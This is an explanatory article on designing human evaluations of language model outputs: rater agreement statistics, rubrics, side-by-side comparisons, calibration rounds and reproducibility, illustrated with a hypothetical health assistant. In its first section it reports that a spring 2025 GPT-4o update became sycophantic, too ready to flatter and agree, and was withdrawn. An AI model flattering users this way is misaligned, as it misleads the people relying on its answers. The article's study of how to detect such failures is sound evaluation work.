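# Designing human evaluations of language model outputs

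## What raters judge and how their agreement is measured

In a human evaluation of a language model, people read what the model wrote and record their judgement as a score, a yes or no, or a choice between two responses. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, compares this method with two cheaper ones, automatic metrics and AI judges. Automatic metrics compute something about the text, such as how many words it shares with a reference answer. AI judges are language models that rate model outputs.

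Companies run human evaluations before they release a model, and academics run them to show that a new method beats an old one. The academic evaluations are mostly small. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers from the 2024 and 2025 computational linguistics conferences and found a median of three raters and 170 judged samples among the papers that reported these numbers. Of the papers that described their raters, half recruited domain experts, 31% recruited students, and in 13% the authors did some of the rating.

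Most of these evaluations compare versions of a system, and some help decide whether to release one. In spring 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, did well in OpenAI's evaluations and in A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old. A few expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway. It then withdrew the update because the model had become sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree.

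People also check AI judges. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested over 50 models on translation into 29 languages, using a panel of three AI judges to score the output and professional annotators to check the panel. Such checks have become more common, though not steadily. Mei and colleagues found that the share of relevant papers at EMNLP, a large conference, in which people and AI judges rated the same qualities rose from 4% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025.

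Human ratings are still needed, even though AI judges are cheap and half the papers that Mei and colleagues read used them. Some qualities, such as whether a worried reader finds an answer clear, depend on how people respond to the answer. An AI judge's accuracy also varies with the task, the language and the quality being judged, so a team that wants to rely on one needs human ratings from its own task to check it against.

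### Two versions of a health assistant

Suppose a team runs an assistant that people ask health questions, and must decide whether a new version, B, answers them better than the current version, A. The team can pay for 1,000 ratings, each of which is one rater's judgement of one item. An item is what a rater judges at one time, either a question with one response or a question with the responses of A and B side by side. If the team collects K ratings on each of N items, N times K cannot exceed 1,000.

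The team still has to define "better" in a rubric, the written criteria raters are told to judge by. It could mean medical accuracy, clarity, completeness, or how satisfied the person asking would be. The team also has to decide whether a comparison is enough, since B could beat A on most questions and still give dangerous advice on a few. In *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, a survey of evaluation practice, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) distinguish selecting the best model from describing how good that model is, and argue that most evaluations do only the first.

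### Why two raters disagree

Two raters can disagree about a response because one was careless, because the question they were given was unclear, or because they hold different opinions. Suppose someone asks the assistant whether a common painkiller is safe with their blood pressure tablets. One rater may have skimmed the response and missed the warning in the last paragraph. Or both may have read every word, but one took "good answer" to mean medically correct and the other took it to mean easy to follow. Or they may have read carefully and understood the question alike, but one thinks an assistant should send such people to a pharmacist and the other thinks it should explain the risk itself.

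If raters disagree because some are careless, the team needs to add checks on raters, and if the question is unclear, the team needs to rewrite it. If raters hold different opinions, nothing needs fixing, and the team should report the disagreement, since users will probably differ in the same way. The team cannot identify the cause from an agreement score. Mei and colleagues warn that such scores mix real subjectivity with unclear instructions. The practical way to separate the two is to read the items on which raters split and ask the raters for their reasons.

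*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analysed physicians' ratings in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of model responses to health questions. The identity of the physician accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in ratings, so there is little sign that some physicians are generally stricter than others. The criterion they were applying accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case, though this figure also includes one-off errors. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a case lacked information that could in principle have been supplied, but about the same when the medicine itself was ambiguous (an odds ratio of 1.01).

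Evaluation designers may be able to reduce disagreement slightly by adding missing information to their items, though they cannot fill gaps in medical knowledge. Missing information explained about 3% of the variance in disagreement, and the features the study measured left most of the disagreement unexplained.

How much disagreement a team should tolerate depends on the criterion. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends preserving the range of raters' opinions on subjective or cultural matters. On objective and safety-critical points, such as whether two drugs are dangerous together, it treats substantial disagreement as a warning and recommends sending the item to expert review. A health assistant's outputs raise both kinds of question, often in the same response.

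### Reliability and validity

An evaluation is reliable to the extent that repeating it would give the same result, and valid to the extent that its ratings measure the quality they are meant to measure. It can be reliable without being valid.

Suppose the team asks raters without medical training which version's answers are more accurate. B's answers are longer and more confident, and raters tend to mistake length and confidence for knowledge. They may then agree with each other almost perfectly, and a new group of raters may agree with them, even though B gets more doses wrong than A. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* makes the general point that a bias towards long responses can produce stable preferences even where length has nothing to do with correctness. It adds that the same user satisfaction ratings may be a valid measure of perceived helpfulness but an invalid measure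 of factual accuracy.

The GPT-4o update fits this pattern. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy, so good results on its other evaluations were weak evidence about sycophancy, however repeatable they were. The testers' vague unease turned out to be the more valid signal, although one case does not show that unease is usually more valid than evaluation results.

### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

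Inter-rater agreement is the part of reliability that a team can compute from a single run, provided that at least two raters judge the same items. Suppose two raters each judge the same 100 answers from version B and either accept or reject them:

| | Rater 2 accepts | Rater 2 rejects | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rater 1 accepts | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Rater 1 rejects | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

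Percent agreement is the share of items on which the two gave the same rating: 85 + 5 out of 100, or 90%.

This sounds high, but two people who accepted 90% of answers at random, without reading any, would also agree most of the time. Both would accept with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both would reject with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which makes 82% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

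kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement instead, as 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement). Expected disagreement is the probability that two ratings drawn at random from the pool of all 200, 180 accepts and 20 rejects, will differ. That is 2 × 180 × 20 / (200 × 199), or 18.1%. The raters differed on 10% of items, so alpha is 1 − 10/18.1 = 0.45, almost the same as kappa. Alpha's advantage is that it allows any number of raters and missing ratings, while kappa in its basic form needs two raters who both judged every item. On a five-point scale, alpha can also count a 1 against a 5 as a worse disagreement than a 4 against a 5.

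Both figures fall when one answer dominates. If the raters still disagree on ten items but both accept 45 and both reject 45, percent agreement is still 90%, but chance agreement drops to 50% and kappa rises to 0.80. If they instead both accept 90, never both reject, and split the ten disagreements five each way, percent agreement is again 90%, but chance agreement is slightly higher, at 90.5%, and kappa is −0.05.

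Alpha can be negative when one answer is nearly always correct. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) had people record which details research papers gave about their raters. Almost no paper gave the raters' nation of origin, so "not reported" was nearly always the right entry, yet alpha for that question was negative. The paper attributes this to instability caused by the few positive cases, not to substantive disagreement.

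A low kappa can still reflect real disagreement, however. In the table above, rater 2 rejected only five of the ten answers that rater 1 rejected. If the team wants to find the bad health answers, the kappa of 0.44 is a better guide to the raters' reliability than the 90% agreement. The disagreements cancel out if the team only wants B's overall acceptance rate, because both raters accepted exactly 90% of the answers.

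No fixed threshold for agreement suits every task. The same kappa can be adequate for averaging over many answers and useless for screening single ones. Kappa also changes with the share of bad answers, even if the raters judge just as carefully. Kunilovskaya and colleagues call an average alpha of 0.585 decent for their work, which required people to interpret vague descriptions. The same alpha would be alarming if raters were checking a fact about drug safety. A team does better to publish percent agreement, kappa or alpha, and the table of counts together. Mei and colleagues found that only 51% of papers with more than one rater gave any agreement figure.

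### What happened when other teams repeated published evaluations

High agreement within one group of raters does not show that another group would reach the same verdict. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, and their ReproHum project set out to test it by having partner laboratories rerun published human evaluations.

*Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) reports that most of the human evaluations it considered could not be rerun. The researchers began with 177 papers and dropped those that were unsuitable, including any that would cost over $2,000 in payments to raters or needed specialists such as doctors. Fewer than 5% of the remaining 116 gave enough public information to repeat the work, so the researchers wrote to the authors. Only 39% replied,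 and 20 papers remained. The missing details were often unavailable because a graduate student had moved on and nobody had kept the files. The researchers then picked six experiments and found flaws in five. Across the papers they examined in detail, the problems included errors in scripts and manual interference while an experiment was running.

The project gave up on exact repetition. It standardised and, where necessary, corrected each experiment, and planned two new runs of each so that it could compare them with each other as well as with the original. The latest results are in Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, probably the last edition of the series. It covers eight reproductions of six experiments:

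| What raters did | Raters in original; in repeats | Did the order of the systems hold? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chose which of two outputs was closer in meaning to the input | unknown; 120 and 120 | Yes, in both repeats |
| Picked the most and least informative of four summaries | 7; 7 | Yes |
| Scored the readability of question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 5 | 5; 5 | Yes, but every system scored 0.6 to 0.9 points lower |
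| Ranked two summaries by overall quality | 4; 4 and 4 | In one repeat; the other reversed it |
| Scored from 0 to 100 how well a rewritten sentence kept its meaning | 6; 6 | For 6 of 15 pairs of systems |
| Said whether a scientific definition contained an error | 2; 2 | For 1 of 3 pairs of systems |

In the original study in the last row, both raters saw an error in 16%, 33% and 67% of the definitions from three systems. In the repeat, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%, so the clear ranking disappeared. Each system had 300 definitions, so a shortage of items is unlikely to explain the difference. Each study had two raters, and the result depended on who they were.

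A failed reproduction does not show which study was wrong. When Belz and colleagues asked a set of AI judges the same question about definitions, the judges ranked the systems as the original raters had, so the second pair of raters may have been the unusual one. In another part of the project, Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser could not reproduce a result on fluency (*ReproHum #0927-03*), and they had neither the original pool of participants nor the individual responses they needed to find out why.

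These experiments tested systems older and weaker than today's assistants, and the laboratories chose experiments they could afford, so the failure rate is not an estimate for current industrial evaluations. Across the 2023–2025 editions, results tended to repeat better with more raters and simpler judgements. In 13 of the 14 sets of studies with seven or more raters, scores varied by less than 23% on the project's measure of spread relative to the average. However, evaluations with more raters often had simpler tasks too, and one evaluation with just three raters also repeated very well.

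The closest parallel to the health team's case is the experiment on two summaries, whose aim was also to choose between two systems. Four raters compared roughly 65 pairs and gave the winner an average rank of 1.38, against 1.57 for the other system (lower is better). The same system ranked better in one repeat (1.27 against 1.33) but worse in the other (1.49 against 1.46).

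## Rubrics, rating scales and side-by-side comparisons

To stop raters from interpreting "is this answer good?" differently, the health team has to name the quality it cares about, split it into criteria, define each point on the scale and write rules for cases that are hard to score.

Raters can struggle to apply a criterion even when they have its definition. Popp, Keck and colleagues, in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, interviewed 20 people who had just rated texts from a simulated workplace assistant. Nine of them had trouble deciding whether a text was "honest", even though they had a definition. Some thought of honesty as emotional, or felt they needed to know the author's intent. Raters also struggled to separate readability from fluency, and comprehensibility from understandability. Many were unsure at first whether to judge how faithfully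 a text reproduced its source or how well it answered the question. A rubric should therefore specify what to compare the response with, and merge any two criteria that raters cannot tell apart.

### Rewriting a vague criterion

Suppose the health team's first draft reads "The answer is medically accurate (1 to 5)". Raters would have to guess whether an omission counts as an error and how a 3 differs from a 4. A usable version could begin: "Compare the answer with the attached clinical guidance. Look for false statements and missing warnings. Ignore tone, length and layout." It would then define each score:

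| Score | When to give it |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | No false medical statement, and no missing warning that the guidance requires |
| 1 | A false statement or missing warning that would not change what the person should do |
| 0 | A false statement or missing warning that could lead the person to take a wrong dose, combine the wrong medicines or delay care |
| Cannot judge | The guidance does not settle the point |

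Four rules cover the cases that raters would otherwise settle for themselves:

- Partial errors: the worst error sets the score, however much of the rest is right.
- Missing information: if the right advice depends on something the person left out, such as which tablets they take, give a 2 only if the answer asks about it or covers the main possibilities.
- Conflicts between criteria: in a side-by-side comparison, an answer that scores 0 for accuracy loses to one that does not, even if it is much clearer.
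- Ties: choose "no difference" only if you would be equally content for a patient to receive either answer, and record whether both are acceptable or both unacceptable.

Under these rules, an answer that calls ibuprofen safe with blood pressure tablets, and does not mention that it can raise blood pressure, scores 0 even if every other sentence is correct. Another team might prefer to average over errors, which would be reasonable for low-stakes questions. The team should choose the rule, because otherwise each rater will choose their own. Most teams also attach worked examples.

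The rule on missing information probably needs the most care, because *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* found that physicians disagreed more often when a case lacked information.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) measured the effect of this kind of rewriting in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They labelled 100 political texts according to whether they discussed an adversary's domestic politics, using a brief codebook (the social scientist's word for a rubric). They then wrote a new codebook with clearer definitions, explicit rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases, and labelled the same texts again. Krippendorff's alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. This is a large gain, but it comes from one task, and the raters had seen the texts before and had written the new rules themselves, so strangers given the same codebook would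 probably improve by less. Longer instructions can also reduce agreement. Two of the weaker AI models in the experiment agreed less with the human raters under the new codebook.

Nakamura and colleagues recommend that researchers first apply a draft codebook to a small random sample, study the disagreements, and revise the codebook until clearer instructions no longer help. They warn against forcing the remaining unclear cases into a category, for example by counting them all as "no", since this can raise agreement while making the labels less valid. That is why the table above has a "cannot judge" option. It also helps to sit with the first few raters. In Popp and colleagues' study, raters often left the written comment box empty until a supervisor reminded them, but they readily explained their difficulties when asked.

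### Prescriptive and descriptive instructions

Raters using the accuracy rubric must apply the team's standard, even if they disagree with it. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls such instructions prescriptive. With descriptive instructions, raters give their own view.

To show the difference, they assigned 60 people at random to three groups of 20, and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

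| Question and instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

(Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to more than two raters.) The last row is the most useful for a team writing a rubric because it shows that the detailed guidelines produced the agreement. The raters in that row had an official-sounding question and a definition, but they agreed no more than people giving their personal opinion, and they tended to disagree about the same posts.

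Prescriptive instructions let a team measure how often responses meet a stated standard. If two raters disagree, either one misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap, and the team can fix either problem. But if the clinical guidance is out of date, careful raters will agree on the wrong score.

With descriptive instructions, a team can measure how views vary among its raters. Disagreement may then be the finding, and an agreement score is weak evidence of whether raters did their job well. But Röttger and colleagues estimate that getting a representative spread of opinion on each item takes dozens of raters, if not hundreds, and they cite a study that used 641 raters for only 15 texts.

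The health team needs prescriptive instructions for judging whether a dose is correct and descriptive instructions for "Would you have been satisfied with this answer?" For the second question, the team should not tell raters what ought to satisfy them. It should also avoid pairing a vague question such as "Is this answer helpful?" with half a page of loose advice, because nobody can then tell whether a rating reflects the advice or the rater's own opinion.

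*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) adds a simple step to prescriptive rating, in which raters record which guideline they applied to each item. According to the paper, most projects lose this information. In the health evaluation, a rater who gives a 0 could tick "dose", "interaction", "missing warning" or "delayed care". If two raters then disagree, the team can see whether they noticed different errors or judged the same error differently.

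### Yes/no criteria, numerical scales and comparisons

A yes/no criterion is the easiest format to define because the team only has to describe one boundary, but it loses information about degree. Two of the five people who used yes/no questions in Popp and colleagues' study asked for options such as "partly true".

A numerical scale captures degree, but only if raters use the points alike. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), 15 raters scored answers in Korean from 1 to 5, after half an hour of training and with a detailed rubric and an example of an answer that deserved a 5. Two raters gave the same answer the same score only 52.2% of the time, and 17.1% of the time their scores were more than two points apart. They agreed most about the worst answers and least about the best ones, which is a problem when comparing two strong versions of an assistant, because most of their answers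 will score near the top of the scale. There is also no agreed number of points for a scale. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that human and AI ratings matched best on a scale from 0 to 5. This is useful for checking an AI judge, but it does not show that people rate most accurately on that scale.

Raters in a side-by-side comparison do not need to share a scale, because a strict rater and a lenient one can still agree that B is better than A. The method goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who argued in 1927 that people compare two things more reliably than they rate one on its own.

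Popp and colleagues tested the same eight texts, from four language models, in four formats: yes/no questions, a five-point scale, pairwise comparison, and best–worst scaling, in which the rater picks the best and worst of four texts. GPT-4 came first and Mistral-7B last in every format, but the middle of the ranking changed. Luminous-Base beat Llama-2 in pairwise comparisons and lost to it in best–worst scaling. Each format had only five raters, and they were different people each time, so the change could easily be due to the raters rather than the formats.

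Raters took 26 minutes on average with the five-point scale and 61 with pairwise comparison, and the paper concludes that the scale is the most cost-effective method. But raters had to compare all 28 possible pairs of the eight texts, so each pair took about 2.2 minutes, against 3.3 minutes for each text on the scale. The health team has only two versions, and therefore one pair for each question, so comparison should take less time. In machine translation, *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) estimates that ranking two translations side by side costs about a third less than marking the individual errors in them.

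### JudgmentBench: 51 lawyers try both methods

The most direct test of rubrics against comparisons comes from law. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience and gave them 30 realistic tasks, such as analysing a deposition or revising an indemnity clause. The tasks came with rubrics that legal experts had written for Harvey, a legal AI company.

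The researchers built in differences in quality to check the ratings against. They prompted one model, Claude Opus 4.6, to answer each task at three levels of depth, precision, completeness, reasoning, judgement and nuance, called "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". On each task, a lawyer either scored one answer from each level with the rubric or compared the three answers in pairs, with no ties allowed. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

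For each task, the researchers pooled the lawyers' judgements into a ranking of the three levels and calculated its rank correlation with the intended order, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse. The correlation averaged 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. The median time was 1.92 minutes for a comparison and 4.73 minutes for a rubric score.

The two methods differed much less on individual judgements. Lawyers preferred the answer of higher intended quality in 66.9% of comparisons, and that answer scored higher on the rubric in 54.2% (counting ties as half; guessing would give 50%). Most of the 0.908 comes from pooling. Each of the 90 combinations of task and pair of quality levels had about 17 comparisons. If 17 people judge independently and each is right 66.9% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time. If each is right 54.2% of the time,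 that falls to about 64%.

The rubrics did badly mainly because they rarely separated the answers. On single criteria, answers from different levels received the same points about three-quarters of the time. A criterion that awards a point for mentioning a clause gives the same point to a shrewd discussion of it and a dull one.

The biggest problem for the health team in relying on this result is length. The answer intended to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so a lawyer who always picked the longer answer would have seemed almost perfectly accurate. Yang and colleagues therefore regenerated the weaker answers to be longer than the excellent ones and brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 comparisons. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

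They split the original advantage with a simple model. Let Q be the advantage due to everything except length, and L the advantage of being longer:

before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Subtracting gives L = 13.3 points, and adding gives Q = 7.0. About two-thirds of the advantage over guessing is therefore associated with length. Without the length effect, the win rate would be 57.0%, not far above the 54.2% for rubrics. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of answers and the rubric figure isn't corrected for length. Both estimates depend on the assumptions that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, and that regenerating an answer changes only its length. Some of L may also be real quality, since a longer legal analysis can contain more useful points.

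The intended order is open to question. It reflects what the researchers asked the model to produce, and they checked it with one senior lawyer and an AI judge, which preferred "excellent" to "good" answers in 69 of 100 pairs. In comparisons, the seven lawyers with at least 20 years' experience picked the intended winner only 55.7% of the time. Seven is a small sample, but the result fits the possibility that part of the difference was polish, which experienced lawyers discount. The researchers also took the rubrics as given, so the experiment shows only that these rubrics missed these differences. A rubric with well-defined levels of analytical depth might have done better.

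I think the result still supports using comparisons to measure which version people prefer overall, as long as the team controls for length. It is much weaker evidence that comparisons identify the better answer.

### What rubrics offer: the HealthBench criteria

A side-by-side comparison doesn't show whether either answer is acceptable. If someone describes crushing chest pain and neither answer tells them to call an ambulance, raters may still prefer the one that is kinder and better organised, and the evaluation will record a success. Both answers would fail a yes/no criterion on emergency advice.

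HealthBench uses criteria of this kind. In the part that tests agreement, physicians judged whether a response met one of 34 criteria that a group of physicians had agreed on, covering matters such as emergency referrals and asking for missing context. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* reports 60,896 such judgements by 186 physicians, who marked the criterion as met 77.0% of the time. Because each judgement concerns one criterion, a developer can see where a model fails. Ratings of versions A and B also remain useful when the developer adds version C, whereas a side-by-side comparison of A and B gives no information about C.

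The physicians did not agree especially well. They split on 22.5% of cases, and nearly every case had just two raters, so agreement was about 77.5%. If each rater says "met" 77% of the time, chance agreement is 0.77² + 0.23² = 64.6%, so kappa is roughly (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) = 0.36. OpenAI's own analysis puts agreement at 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between physicians and an AI judge, presumably because it calculated agreement differently. Rubrics are therefore useful for showing what went wrong rather than for making experts agree.

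Better wording might not help HealthBench much. Criteria that required more of a value judgement produced more disagreement, but wording explained only about 1% of it, and the choice of criterion explained between 3.6% and 6.9%. This looks inconsistent with the jump from 0.27 to 0.64 that Nakamura and colleagues achieved. I suspect the results differ because they began with an underspecified codebook, while physicians had already refined the HealthBench criteria. If so, the health team's first rewrite should help a lot, but the gains should be small by the fifth.

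### Ties, order, length and labels

Raters in a side-by-side comparison will sometimes see no difference. Yang and colleagues made them choose anyway, to get some information from every vote, but raters who are forced to choose may decide on something trivial. If the team allows ties, it has to decide in advance how to count them. For example, if B wins 400 of 1,000 comparisons, A wins 350 and 250 are ties, B's win rate is 53.3% with the ties dropped, 52.5% with each counted as half a win, and 40% with all of them counted against B. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) tried these three methods on existing preference data. The typical pair of models had 11.4% ties, rising to 21.1% where the models were close, and close contests stayed close under all three methods.

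The question raters are asked affects ties far more than the counting method does. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), people called a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% when choosing an overall winner. The models may have been equally safe, or the conversations may never have tested safety. Either way, asking "which answer is safer?" is likely to waste much of the health team's budget. A yes/no safety criterion on deliberately risky prompts would be better. Easy prompts are also wasteful. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found ties 37% more likely on the prompts GPT-4.1 rated easiest.

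The order of the two answers can also affect which one is chosen. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, showed the judges each pair in both orders. They chose whichever response came first both times in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second both times in 4.2%. People may differ, but the same precaution applies and requires no extra ratings. B should come first in a random half of the ratings. If B then wins 60% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, its balanced win rate is 55%, whereas a team that always put B first would have reported 60%.

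Length is harder to deal with because it is part of the answer. JudgmentBench suggests that looking only at pairs of similar length is not enough. Even in the quarter of pairs with the smallest difference in length, lawyers preferred the intended winner 64.0% of the time, and a larger difference did not clearly increase that rate. They may have been responding to which answer was longer rather than to how much longer it was. Looking at the questions where A's answer is longer is more informative. If B wins only when its answer is longer, the team should have B produce shorter answers and run the comparison again.

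Blinding means hiding which system wrote which answer. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people chose between human and AI passages as the better match for a literary style. Without labels, they chose the AI passage 55.3% of the time. Their choices shifted when labels named the author as human or AI, even with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable effect of labels on ratings of short stories, which averaged 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with none. That experiment had only about 250 ratings across the three conditions, so it could have missed a modest effect. Brand names can also matter, at least to AI judges. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues found that the label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered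 them, whichever model had written the text.

The evidence on human raters is mixed, but hiding the version names takes so little effort that the health team should do it anyway. The team should also keep the developers of B from rating, since they may recognise its style without a label.

### Using ratings and comparisons together

Two recent papers argue for collecting both ratings and comparisons. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, treat a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of borderline quality, which puts both kinds of judgement on one scale. In their simulations, combining the two worked better than either alone when the order of the top items mattered most and the system directed comparisons to those items. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, argue that ratings should come first, because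 a few quick ratings show roughly which candidates are good, while early comparisons may pair two poor ones. Once the good candidates are known, comparisons separate them better than further ratings do.

Both papers rely on simulated raters and are about picking the best few from a large pool. A team with 20 candidate prompts for its assistant could use the method directly. The health team has two versions and mixes for a different reason. It wants to know which version people prefer and whether each is safe.

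The team could, for example, use 600 ratings for blind comparisons in random order and 400 for the accuracy rubric, 200 for each version. Suppose B wins 58% of the comparisons, but 12 of its 200 answers score 0 for accuracy, compared with 3 of A's. The team should hold B back and read those 12 answers, along with the reasons raters ticked, to see whether the low scores share a cause.

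## Calibration examples and rater training

A rubric cannot cover every case. Two raters may both know that the health team wants answers to include required warnings, yet disagree about whether a particular missing warning matters. In a calibration round before the evaluation, raters score the same few answers, compare their scores with those that experts have agreed on, and discuss the differences.

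### How a calibration round works

The health team's round could run like this:

1. Two clinicians independently score 40 answers with the rubric. They discuss every answer on which they differ, agree on a score, and write a sentence or two explaining it.
2. The raters score 20 of these answers, the practice set, without seeing the clinicians' scores or each other's.
3. The raters see the agreed scores and reasons, and discuss the answers they missed.
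4. The team rewrites whatever in the rubric caused the misses, and the clinicians check whether any of their own scores should change as a result.
5. The raters score the other 20 answers, the test set, again on their own. The team compares how often they match the clinicians on the two sets.

If only one rater misses an answer, that rater probably needs feedback, but if most raters miss it in the same direction, the rubric may be unclear or the clinicians may be wrong.

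Raters need to score alone before they talk, because otherwise the team cannot tell how much they disagreed initially. For *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025), graduate students reviewed a pilot sequence together and discussed how to interpret each part of the rubric. The discussion may well have helped them, but a joint review produces no earlier individual scores for comparison.

The team should also write down how the raters decide to interpret the rubric. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three contracted raters independently scored five voice assistant sessions, then met with a moderator to agree on what the rubric meant. They left its wording unchanged and kept only informal notes of their interpretations, so anyone repeating the study would have the rubric without the interpretations the raters agreed on.

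With only 20 answers in the test set, a single rater's improvement could easily be luck. If a rater matches the clinicians on 13 of 20 practice answers and 16 of 20 test answers, the gain is 15 percentage points, but its standard error is about 14 points. Pooling the raters gives a more precise estimate, but the test answers may be easier than the practice answers. To rule that out, the team could split the raters into two groups that take the sets in opposite orders and hold separate discussions.

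Larger calibration sets use more ratings, and the total grows with the number of raters. At 40 answers each, five raters would use 200 of the team's 1,000 ratings on calibration, and 20 raters would use 800. A full round therefore makes sense only for a small group whose members will each rate many answers afterward.

### Clear passes, clear failures and borderline cases

Here are three calibration examples for the accuracy rubric. In each, a healthy adult has asked how much paracetamol to take for a headache.

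| Answer | Agreed score | Clinicians' reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "1 or 2 tablets (500 mg). Wait 4 hours before more. Max 8 in 24 hours. Some cold remedies have paracetamol in, count those." | 2 (clear pass) | The dose, the interval, the limit and the required warning are all correct. Ignore the abrupt style. |
| "Sorry to hear you're feeling rough! Paracetamol is a gentle and effective choice. Take two 500 mg tablets every three hours, up to twelve a day, and avoid other products that contain it." | 0 (clear failure) | Twelve tablets is 6 g, and the daily limit is 4 g. A kind tone and a correct warning do not make up for a dangerous dose. |
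| "Take one or two 500 mg tablets up to four times a day, at least four hours apart, and no more than eight in 24 hours." | 1 (borderline) | Everything here is correct, but the warning about other products is missing. The person has not mentioned taking any. |

The calibration examples deliberately include a curt answer as the clear pass and a friendly one as the clear failure. If all the good examples were warm and polished, raters could match the clinicians' ratings by rewarding polish, and would then miss a fluent answer that gives the wrong dose.

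The borderline case is most likely to change the rubric. One clinician might give it a 0, because the rubric reserves that score for omissions that "could lead" to a wrong dose, and someone could take a cold remedy as well. But on that reading almost any missing warning would earn a 0, and raters would hardly ever use the 1. The clinicians could settle on a 1 and change "could lead" to "is likely to lead, given what the person has said". It would then help to add a fourth example, scored 0, in which the same answer goes to someone who says they are also taking flu sachets, so that raters can see which fact changes the score.

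A set of examples without borderline cases can make agreement look better than it is. In *GANDR* (2026), a study of AI-written legal answers, two people and an AI judge scored 120 answers from 1 to 5. Agreement between the people and the judge looked excellent overall, with a weighted kappa, which penalises large gaps more than small ones, of 0.845. They matched well on answers the judge scored 1 or 5, but both people gave a 5 to every answer the judge scored 4. These disagreements changed no pass/fail decisions, but they could hide the difference between two strong versions of an assistant.

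Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, suggest assembling the calibration set by hand so that it covers the range of quality raters will meet later. Raters who saw only excellent and terrible translations would give mostly extreme scores.

### Evidence that training works

The closest published match to the health team's round is a mental health study, *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues, 2026). Three experts wrote a rubric for chatbot responses to people seeking support and agreed on scores for a calibration set. Seven graduate trainees in clinical psychology scored one part of the set, attended a workshop on their disagreements, and then scored a different part. Each trainee gave about 400 scores per round.

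Six of the seven trainees matched the experts more often after the workshop. Their average agreement rose from 74.2% to 78.8%, with individual gains of between 0.8 and 7.8 points. The seventh trainee's agreement fell from 69.9% to 69.0%, and the researchers dropped that trainee from the panel. The reported average gain of 4.6 points excludes this trainee. The average gain for all seven is 3.8 points.

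The workshop's contribution to the gain is hard to estimate because there was no comparison group that skipped it. The 400 scores in each round came from only five conversation turns, so the turns in the later round may just have been easier. The two trainees who gained most were among the three who started lowest. The workshop may have helped those who needed it, but their first scores may also have been low by chance.

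Training (developing the manual, expert calibration, onboarding and workshops) took 55 of the project's 218 hours of human work and $4,000 of its $10,528.

Very short training seems to do less. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked crowd workers whether stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or from GPT-3, then a leading model. Untrained workers were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The researchers then tried three kinds of training, with a new group of 130 workers for each kind of training and each kind of text:

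- Detailed instructions on which features help and which mislead: 52% correct.
- Three practice texts, with the right answer and an explanation after each guess: 55%.
- The same practice texts, each paired with a text from the other source: 53%.

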